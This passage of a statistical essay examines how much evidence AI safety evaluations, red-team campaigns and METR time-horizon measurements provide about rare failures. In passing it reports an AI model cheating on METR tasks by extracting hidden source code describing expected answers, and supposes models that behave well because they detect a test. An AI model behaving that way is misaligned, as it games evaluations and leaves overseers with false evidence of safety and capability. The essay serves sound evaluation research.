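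*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates this number for self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

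Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% takes far more driving, 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars are in fact 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, or for about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles. The fleet could therefore show that it is no worse than human drivers on injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months.

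*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo's estimates of billions of miles rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection makes little difference to RAND's figures. RAND used the exact formula to calculate the 275 million miles, and its estimates of 8.8 and 11 billion miles each correspond to almost 100 expected deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

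### How much testing can prior evidence replace?

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers know about the cars before they reach the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds this knowledge using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a probability θ that the car already meets its engineering goal, because the details of a complete prior would be hard to justify. In the paper's example, the goal is a death rate one-hundredth of human drivers'. Of all the priors consistent with θ, the method uses the one least favourable to the safety claim.

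When there have been no deaths, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a death rate exactly at the goal and the rest on a rate just above the human one. The number of miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then about

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε),

where p is the human death rate, ε is the goal, and 19 comes from the odds of 19 to 1 that correspond to 95%. With θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the evidence has to improve them by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with θ = 0.95 needs no road testing at all.

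The reduction in testing is therefore only as well justified as the choice of θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove that the machine-learning software driving the car is correct.

A good track record provides limited evidence that the next design will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of its m previous uses, someone with no other knowledge should give the next use an (m + 1)/(m + 2) probability of success. A prior of 0.9 that a new design meets its safety goal would therefore require eight earlier designs, all known to have met the goal. If the goal is a death rate 100 times below the human rate, showing by driving alone that just one design meets it would take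 about 27 billion miles without a death.

After one death, the conservative method with θ = 0.9 requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, whereas a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. Under the least favourable prior in this case, a car that meets its engineering goal is so safe that a death is almost impossible, so one death is strong evidence that the car misses the goal. The method also never supports a rate below the engineering goal, however many miles the car drives without a death, because the assessor has expressed no belief about such rates.

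Software updates require further testing. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version still needs about 19 million miles of its own, or about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can greatly alter its behaviour, so evidence from earlier versions may not apply. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the conservative method, adds that a death during testing would call for a redesign, which could make the data on deaths obsolete. AI developers face the same difficulty whenever they retrain a model.

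### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

The factors of 2.1 and 171 measure how much evidence an assessor needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint from July 2026, calculates how much evidence an AI evaluation supplies. In a red-team evaluation, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about the model. On one, it has an unacceptable failure rate p_u, and on the other, it has an acceptable rate p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under the unacceptable rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. For a clean result in n independent trials, it is

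[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The probability of seeing no failures on all 520 is 59% if the model's failure rate is 0.001 per prompt, and 77% if it is 0.0005. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 56% after seeing no failures.

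Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result provides 0.375 bits in favour of the lower rate. Each failure would add one bit in favour of the higher rate, because that rate is twice the lower one. The 520 trials would still contribute about 0.375 bits for the lower rate, so a single failure among them would leave 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 bits in favour of the higher rate.

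The balance changes with the rates under comparison:

| Rates compared | Clean result, bits for the lower rate | One failure, bits | Probability of the lower rate after a clean result, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.005 | 3.78 | 2.77 for the lower rate | 93% |
| 0.001 and 0.0005 | 0.375 | 0.625 for the higher rate | 56% |
| 0.0001 and 0.00005 | 0.038 | 0.963 for the higher rate | 50.7% |
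| 0.00001 and 0.000005 | 0.004 | 0.996 for the higher rate | 50.1% |

A model that fails once in 100 trials on average would produce about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing none is strong evidence against that failure rate. A model that fails once in 100,000 trials would almost certainly produce no failures in 520, and so would a model that fails half as often. The test therefore can't help distinguish between those two models.

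A clean result and a single failure in 520 trials carry equal evidence, half a bit each, when the higher rate is about 0.00133. Above this rate, Kaur describes the clean result as the stronger evidence, 1.4 times as strong at a rate of 0.01. The two results favour different rates only until the higher rate reaches about 0.00267. Beyond that, a single failure also favours the lower rate, because the higher one would typically have produced more failures. The comparison at 0.01 is therefore between two results that both favour the lower rate.

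### The evidential ceiling

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. For evidence of safety, the ceiling is the value of a clean result on the largest affordable number of trials. To make the odds of safety 1/τ times better, a clean test needs about

n = −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

trials. With p_s at half of p_u, doubling the odds of safety takes 1,386 trials at p_u = 0.001 and 138,629 at p_u = 0.00001. Improving them a hundredfold takes 9,204 and 921,028.

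The factor by which testing must raise the odds of safety depends on the stakes and on prior belief. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is safe. The regulator should approve release only if the odds of safety reach 100 to 1. A regulator who starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of safety needs only a tenfold improvement, which takes half as many trials. The prior matters in the same way for self-driving cars.

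Kaur assumes that no one can run more than 100,000 trials, which is as many prompts as OpenAI ran in the o1 deception test. Under that assumption, a clean result cannot even double the odds when p_u is below about 0.000014, or one in 72,000. Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem and recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for such failures. The limit depends on the number of trials, however, and with ten million it falls to about one in 7 million.

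### Eight test suites

Kaur applies these calculations to eight evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. Seven are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. None is large enough to meet that standard for a failure rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time, and the largest suite 12% of the time. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, it would pass the largest suite 98% of the time, and a suite would have to be about 140 times as large to meet the 5% standard.

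Comparing two models' failure rates is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur used simulations to estimate how often each test suite would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The suites would detect it between 15% and 59% of the time, with AdvBench at 23%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

Kaur used only the number of questions in each suite for these calculations and applied the same assumed failure rates to all of them. The audit therefore shows what tests of a given size could detect, not how well the prompts elicit harmful behaviour. The suites also measure different things. The largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, and the 250 prompts Kaur counts from XSTest are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. Neither measures how often a model produces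 harmful output, so the comparison is weakest at both ends of the size range.

To tell whether a test is large enough, evaluators only need to decide which failure rate would be unacceptable. They don't need to know the category's true failure rate, though Kaur sometimes writes as if they did. If one failure in 10,000 uses would be too many, a run of AdvBench with no failures provides almost no evidence that the rate is lower than that, whatever the true rate is.

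### Independence, scoring and the factor of two

The formula assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts, and the 0.375 bits would fall to about 0.11. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation itself for published limits.

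Outsiders often can't make such a correction. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led its Claude 2 model to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many responses failed in total, so readers can't calculate the share that were harmful. Among nine developer reports, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none with enough information to correct for correlation.

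The dependence between trials is more extreme if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. The clean trials then all have the same cause, so running more of them adds almost no evidence that the failure is rare.

The calculation also takes the scoring rule as given. A stricter grader that flags borderline answers raises both failure rates, so a clean result is stronger evidence, but about a broader and milder class of failures. A grader that misses failures weakens the evidence from a clean result, to about a tenth if it catches only one failure in ten. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), one automated classifier flagged 3 of 1,040 responses, none of which was among the 48 labelled as successful attacks. Even a million clean trials scored by a grader like that would provide almost no evidence about the failures that matter.

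Widening the gap between the two hypothesized failure rates has a limited effect on the evidence from clean results. Comparing 0.001 with 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 raises the value of 520 clean trials from 0.375 to 0.68 bits. Comparing 0.001 with a rate of zero would raise it only to 0.75 bits, because a clean result has probability 0.59 at a rate of 0.001 and can't have a probability above 1 at any other rate. The gap has a larger effect on the evidence from a failure. With a tenfold difference, one failure in 520 trials is worth 2.6 bits instead of 0.625, and the higher rate at which one failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence moves from 0.00133 to about 0.0025.

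### Tests that better separate safe from unsafe models

Besides running more trials, evaluators can get more evidence by trying harder to make the model fail. Suppose an expert spends a week trying to make a model explain how to build a weapon. Kaur writes q₁ for the chance that such a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ for the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the ratio is one ninth, or 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. If the unsafe model failed on ordinary prompts at a rate of 0.001 and the acceptable one at 0.0005, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to get as much evidence.

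A failed campaign can be weak evidence of safety even if the campaign usually succeeds against unsafe models. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.85, the campaign breaks almost any model, and a failure provides only 0.58 bits of evidence. If both are 0.9, it provides none. A published attack success rate is therefore not enough to determine how much evidence a failure would provide.

If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. Counting each message as an independent trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second trial starts afresh with a different tester or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

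Kaur's values for q₁ and q₀ are illustrative, and estimating the real values again runs into the problem of small samples. To estimate q₁, evaluators must run the campaign against reference models they know are unsafe. If ten independent campaigns all succeed, the one-sided 95% lower limit on q₁ is only 74%. At that limit, with q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign against the new model would provide 1.8 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Estimating q₀ is harder, because evaluators need reference models they know are acceptable. And if the new model behaves differently when it detects a test but the reference models do not, even a q₁ that is accurate for the reference models will overstate the evidence.

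Unlike random trials, expert campaigns test whether a determined person can make the model fail. Developers can't convert the result into a failure rate over ordinary traffic unless they know how often users make similar attempts. Whether a determined person can succeed may be what matters when the failure is giving out a weapon recipe, but developers still need the rate for a coding assistant that occasionally deletes the wrong file.

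## Why do standard errors grow away from the centre of the data?

The limits described so far apply only to the kind of input that the evaluators tested. For much harder or much easier tasks, evaluators can estimate a failure rate from a curve fitted to all their results, but the estimate becomes less certain farther from most of the data. The simplest such curve is a straight line.

### The error of a fitted line

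Suppose an evaluator gives a model n tasks of known difficulty x and records a score y for each. The scores scatter around a straight line with variance σ². Least squares, the standard fitting method, chooses the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the points. This line always passes through the average difficulty x̄ and the average score ȳ, so its height at a chosen difficulty x₀ is

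ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄),

where b is the estimated slope. Both ȳ and b would come out differently in another sample. The average score has variance σ²/n. The slope has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the n difficulties from their mean. In the formula for the height, the distance x₀ − x̄ multiplies any error in the slope, so the slope contributes (x₀ − x̄)²σ²/Sxx to the variance. The errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated when all scores are equally noisy, so the two variances add up:

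variance at x₀ = σ² [1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx].

The term 1/n reflects uncertainty about the height of the line and is the same at every difficulty. The other term reflects uncertainty about its slope. It is zero at the mean difficulty, where changing the slope doesn't move the line, and grows with the square of the distance from the mean. Having more tasks, or tasks more widely spread in difficulty, increases Sxx and so reduces the uncertainty about the slope.

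If s is the standard deviation of the difficulties, Sxx equals ns². At a distance of z standard deviations from the mean, the standard error is then (σ/√n)√(1 + z²). For 100 tasks this gives:

| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Standard error | Multiple of the error at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.14σ | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.22σ | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.32σ | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.51σ | 5.1 |

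The last column is the same for any number of tasks, because adding tasks with the same spread of difficulties reduces all the standard errors by the same proportion. An estimate of the line three standard deviations from the mean therefore needs 1,000 tasks to be as precise as an estimate at the mean from 100 tasks.

This standard error is for the average score at a given difficulty. A single new score also scatters around the line with variance σ². With 100 tasks, this scatter is much larger than the error in the line, so the standard error of a prediction for one new score rises only from 1.005σ at the mean difficulty to 1.05σ at three standard deviations from it. A plot that shows the range for single scores can therefore hide how much less certain the line is at the edges.

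### Failure rates on the log-odds scale

A straight line is a poor model of a failure rate, because it eventually falls below 0 or rises above 1. Logistic regression fits the line to the log-odds of failure instead:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + βx.

A failure rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of one in 1,000 has log-odds of −6.9. When failures are rare, adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the failure rate by about 2.7, so a difference in log-odds corresponds to a ratio of failure rates.

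The variance formula keeps its form, except that each trial now counts with a weight w = p(1 − p):

variance of the log-odds at x₀ ≈ 1/Σw + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σw(x − x̄)²,

where x̄ is now the weighted mean. A trial with a 50% chance of failure has a weight of 0.25, and one with a 0.1% chance has a weight of 0.001. The centre of the data is therefore close to the difficulties at which the model both succeeds and fails often, even if the evaluator ran most of the trials elsewhere.

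An evaluator runs 100 trials at each of three difficulty levels, −2, 0 and 2, and a model fails 12%, 50% and 88% of the time, so the log-odds of failure equal the difficulty. The evaluator then extends the curve relating difficulty to failure rate to routine tasks with a difficulty of −6.9, where it predicts a failure rate of about one in 1,000. The delta method converts an error in log-odds to percentage points by multiplying it by the steepness of the curve at that point, p(1 − p), where p is the predicted failure rate.

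| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty −6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 50% | 0.10% |
| Standard error, log-odds | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Standard error, percentage points | 3.7 | 0.08 |
| 95% interval | 43% to 57% | 0.02% to 0.45% |
| Upper limit ÷ lower limit | 1.3 | 20 |

In percentage points, the estimate for routine tasks looks almost 50 times as precise as the one for difficulty 0. But on the log-odds scale, the routine-task estimate's error is five times as large, and its interval spans a factor of 20. The difference comes from the multiplier p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to 0.001 between the two columns and far outweighs the growth in the underlying error. For a rare failure, the standard error in log-odds nearly equals the relative standard error of the failure rate.

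For the intervals in the table, the evaluator calculates the limits in log-odds and then converts them to rates. If the evaluator instead took 1.96 delta-method standard errors on either side of 0.10%, the interval would run from −0.05% to 0.25% and have the same faults as the Wald interval near zero.

If the evaluator had spent all 300 trials on routine tasks, the most likely result would have been no failures, which gives a two-sided upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate. The fitted curve gives an upper limit of 0.45% without any routine trials, but this improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the log-odds keep following a straight line from −2 down to −6.9.

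### Ability scores

Psychometrics, the study of tests and measurement, has a well-developed theory of such errors. Item response theory describes a test-taker by an ability θ and each question, or item, by a difficulty b and a slope a. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When an item's difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, the chance of success is 50%, and a larger slope makes that chance change faster around that point. The estimated ability is the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. When the test-taker is an AI model, the items can be benchmark questions or software tasks.

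The precision of the estimate depends on a quantity called information. If ability rises slightly, the expected score on an item rises at a rate of aP(1 − P). The score also varies by chance, with variance P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the rate by the variance gives the item's information, a²P(1 − P). The information in a whole test is the sum over its items, and

standard error of ability = 1/√(information).

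An item that a test-taker is almost certain to get right has P(1 − P) near zero and contributes almost nothing. For a test of 100 items, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the errors are:

| Ability | Expected wrong answers | Information | Standard error of ability | Standard error of the score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 27 | 19.7 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.5 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
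| 3 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 0.8 |

The standard error of ability grows exponentially with distance from the centre of the data, whereas the error of a fitted line grows in proportion to distance. Once wrong answers are rare, each further unit of ability multiplies the standard error by about 1.65. The information is then almost equal to the expected number of wrong answers, so the standard error is about one over the square root of that number. The relative standard error of a small failure rate depends on the expected number of failures in the same way.

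The formula understates the uncertainty in the bottom row. A model with an ability of 5 answers all 100 items correctly about half the time. When it does, there is no finite estimate of its ability, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability, just as a test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

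### An error for each score level

Test publishers traditionally summarised an exam's precision in one number, the standard error of measurement, which is an average over everyone who takes it. If the abilities of people taking the 100-item test are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 0.23. This is close to the error for people near the middle, but the error at ability 3 is twice as large.

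Psychometricians therefore also calculate a conditional standard error of measurement, which is the standard error for people at a particular score level. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, call for test makers to report it at several score levels where possible, and near any pass mark. A licensing exam for nurses, for example, needs to be accurate near the pass mark, and high average precision doesn't make up for a large error there.

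The interpretation of a conditional standard error depends on the scale. In the table, the error of the percentage score falls steadily towards the top of the ability range, while the error of the ability score rises. A publisher could therefore truthfully claim that the exam is most precise for the best candidates if it reports percentage scores, or least precise for them if it reports ability scores. Candidates with abilities of 4 and 5 differ by only about one point on the percentage scale, so even a small error in points is large enough to hide the difference between them.

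### Percentiles

The same problem arises when evaluators grade outputs by severity and want to know how bad the worst ones are. They might ask for the 99.9th percentile of a harm score, the level that only one output in a thousand exceeds. Statisticians call such a level a quantile, and write q for the share of outputs below it. In a large sample of n outputs, the variance of an estimated quantile is about

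q(1 − q)/(n f²),

where f is the density of the distribution at the quantile, the share of outputs per unit of the score.

The numerator and n come from the variance of the share of sampled outputs that fall below the true quantile, which is q(1 − q)/n. Dividing by f² converts that error from a share of outputs into units of the score. An error of 0.1% in the share shifts the estimate much further where outputs are sparse than where they are dense, because a wider range of scores is needed to cover 0.1% of the outputs.

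For 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, the formula gives:

| Percentile | True value | Error in the share of outputs, percentage points | Density f | Standard error of the quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 90th | 1.28 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 99th | 2.33 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.12 |
| 99.9th | 3.09 | 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.30 |

Between the median and the 99.9th percentile, the standard error of the share falls to a sixteenth, but the density falls to less than a hundredth. The standard error of the quantile therefore becomes about 7.5 times as large.

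The figure of 0.30 is itself unreliable. The formula is a large-sample approximation that requires many observations on both sides of the quantile, but on average only one of 1,000 draws lies above the 99.9th percentile, and in 37% of samples none does. The estimate then depends on one or two extreme values, whose distribution is skewed, so 1.96 standard errors on either side do not make a proper 95% interval. Without assuming a shape for the distribution, an evaluator can't give a 95% upper limit for the percentile until there are enough draws for the largest to have a 95% chance of exceeding it. That takes 2,995 draws, the same as the number needed to claim that a failure is rarer than one in 1,000.

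Using the formula also requires a value for f at a point where there are hardly any data to estimate it from. Distributions that look similar in the middle can have very different densities in the tail. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has much heavier tails. For 1,000 draws from it, the standard error at the median is about 0.04, the same as for the normal, but at the 99.9th percentile it is about 3.5, nearly 12 times the normal figure. Extreme value theory uses a general model of tails instead of a guess about f.

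### Placing more data at the extremes

Standard errors grow with distance from the data, so evaluators can choose where they are smallest by choosing where to collect data. If all 100 items in the ability test had difficulty 3 instead of 0, the standard error would be 0.20 at ability 3 and 0.47 at ability 0. With half the items at difficulty −3 and half at 3, it would be 0.28 at abilities −3 and 3, and 0.47 at ability 0. Spreading the items evenly from difficulty −5 to 5 would make it nearly constant over this range, with 0.32 at ability 0 and 0.34 at ability 3.

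A straight-line fit is less flexible. When all scores are equally noisy, its standard error is always smallest at the mean difficulty, and how fast it grows from there depends on the difficulties of the tasks the evaluator chooses. If the tasks are spread evenly over a range, the standard error at either end is twice that at the centre. If half the tasks are at each end, it is only 1.4 times as large, but the evaluator has no tasks in between to check whether the relation is a straight line.

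The evaluator can also estimate each difficulty level from its own trials, without fitting a line. The standard error at each level then depends only on the trials there, so extra trials at the extremes can make those estimates the most precise. But without a curve to connect the levels, the evaluator learns nothing about untested levels.

Some distributions have no sparse tail. If a score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is the same everywhere, and the standard error of a quantile estimated from 1,000 draws falls from 0.016 at the median to about 0.001 at the 99.9th percentile.

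With harder items, an evaluator can precisely estimate a capable model's ability, but these items do not directly measure how often the model fails on easy items, where failures are rare. To estimate that rate, the evaluator still has to extrapolate the curve from difficulties where the model fails half the time to difficulties where it fails once in 10,000 attempts.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, publishes one of the best-known capability measures with explicit uncertainty intervals, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert takes, and the agent is usually much faster.

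The statistical model closely resembles item response theory. A post on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

The agent's ability is the logarithm of its horizon h, and a task's difficulty is the logarithm of its length. The slope β here is a property of the agent, not the task. METR computes the intervals with a bootstrap that resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. METR has agents attempt each task several times, but repeated attempts are no substitute for more tasks. According to METR's online tracker for the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

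Because difficulty is on a logarithmic scale, the natural measure of an interval's width is the ratio of its upper limit to its lower limit. The table shows these ratios for Time Horizon 1.1, an expanded task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, and for the older set it replaced.

| Model | 50% horizon, minutes | 95% interval, minutes | Ratio | Ratio on the older tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
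| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 4.3 | 11.5 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is about a hundred times as wide as the one for GPT-4 in minutes, but the two are equally wide when measured as the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound. By that ratio, o3, whose ability falls between theirs, has the narrowest interval. This is roughly what we would expect if precision is best in the middle of the range.

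GPT-4's wide interval may have another cause. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, replacing the assumed straight-line relation between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve. In this fit, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. GPT-4's horizon lies in that range, where a small change in its success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

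The last column is close to an experiment on adding data at the extremes. METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the table, fell from 11.5 to 4.3, while most of the others barely changed. METR had also moved to new evaluation software, but that can't explain the drop, because the interval for Opus 4.5 with the older tasks on the new software was as wide as before, at 106 to 1,258 minutes.

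Newer models soon outgrew the larger suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than 12 times the lower limit and more than twice the length of the suite's longest task, which is no more than 30 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to the tracker in May 2026, the upper limit is about 6.5 times the lower.

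At the edge of METR's task suite, an interval depends heavily on which few long tasks the model happens to fail, so we can't conclude that METR measured Mythos Preview more precisely than Opus 4.6. When METR added Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A ratio is useful for comparing models within the range of the tasks, but beyond that range it is an extrapolation.

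The ratios in the table also predate a correction to METR's method. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The ratio for Mythos Preview comes from the corrected method, so it is only roughly comparable with the January figures.

### When the long tasks drop out

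In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually scores cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these results robust.

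The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work, and almost 900 times the lower limit. The interval became this wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable. In January the opposite had happened, and more data on long tasks had narrowed the intervals.

The lengths of the remaining tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in January and estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, since a task can rank among the longest either because it is long or because someone overestimated it. Correcting for this could lower the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction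 to 60%. The published intervals do not include this error.

In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) concedes that the error bars have typically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models, but points out that the main purpose was to estimate the trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two in one model's horizon changes the estimated growth rate very little. This is a reasonable defence of the measure for the long-run trend, but it doesn't cover claims about what one particular model can do.

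METR has since extended the suite again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements in November. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). More long tasks should narrow the intervals for the strongest models if the human times are accurate.

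### Curves that agree on the data and differ beyond it

The standard error formulas for lines, logistic curves and ability scores all assume that the fitted curve has the right shape. Under that assumption, they measure how much the curve would vary between samples. If the shape is wrong, the curve has a further error that the standard error leaves out, and this error is usually largest where there are no data to reveal it.

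In the example of the evaluator with 100 trials at each of three difficulty levels, the model might also fail on one task in 200 for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as misreading the instructions. The failure rate at difficulty −2 would then rise from 11.9% to 12.4%, a change too small to notice in 100 trials, while the true rate on routine tasks would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Even if the observed rates at the three levels matched the true ones exactly, the fitted curve would predict a rate of about 0.11% for routine tasks, with an upper limit of about 0.49%, which is below the true rate. With 100 times as many trials at the same three levels, the interval would narrow to between 0.09% and 0.13%, making the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

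METR's results contain a real example of the same difficulty. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet AI agents occasionally fail them. A few such failures are so improbable under a steep curve that the fitted curve is shallower. Because there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

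METR also fitted other curves to the same data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The 50% horizons mostly stayed within the published intervals, so at that level the error from the choice of curve is smaller than the error from the choice of tasks. Several curves predicted results on held-out tasks about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, by a small margin.

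Disagreements between curves grow at higher reliability. From any of METR's logistic fits, one can calculate the task length at which the predicted failure rate is 1%, the 99% time horizon:

h × (1/99)^(1/β).

For Opus 4.6, the standard fit has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which imply a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds. The fit with a common slope has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours and an 80% horizon of about 96 minutes, which imply a 99% horizon of roughly two minutes. The two fits differ by a factor of 1.4 at both 50% and 80%, but by a factor of more than six at 99%. Another of METR's alternatives assumes that the model fails at least one time in 200 on tasks of any length, so no task is short enough for a failure rate of one in 1,000.

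METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. The note on limitations estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, while the entire January suite has 228. Almost all of the tasks would also have to work correctly. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

According to the tracker, horizons at higher reliability probably follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. This is weaker evidence than it appears because, as METR acknowledges, both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Even if the 99% horizon did follow the same trend, that would show only how fast it is growing, not the current failure rate on any particular task.

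## Can failures too rare to observe be predicted from milder ones?

Evaluators can often score each output for how harmful it is, or each prompt for how close it comes to making the model fail. These scores vary even when a test produces no failures, and extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from the highest ones to levels that no one has observed. As with METR's horizons, the forecast depends on the shape of a curve beyond the data, but for high scores a theorem describes which shapes to expect.

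### Why high scores tend to follow one family of curves

Suppose an evaluator picks a high threshold u, keeps only the scores above it and subtracts u from each. The results are called exceedances. Their distribution depends less than one might expect on the distribution of the original scores.

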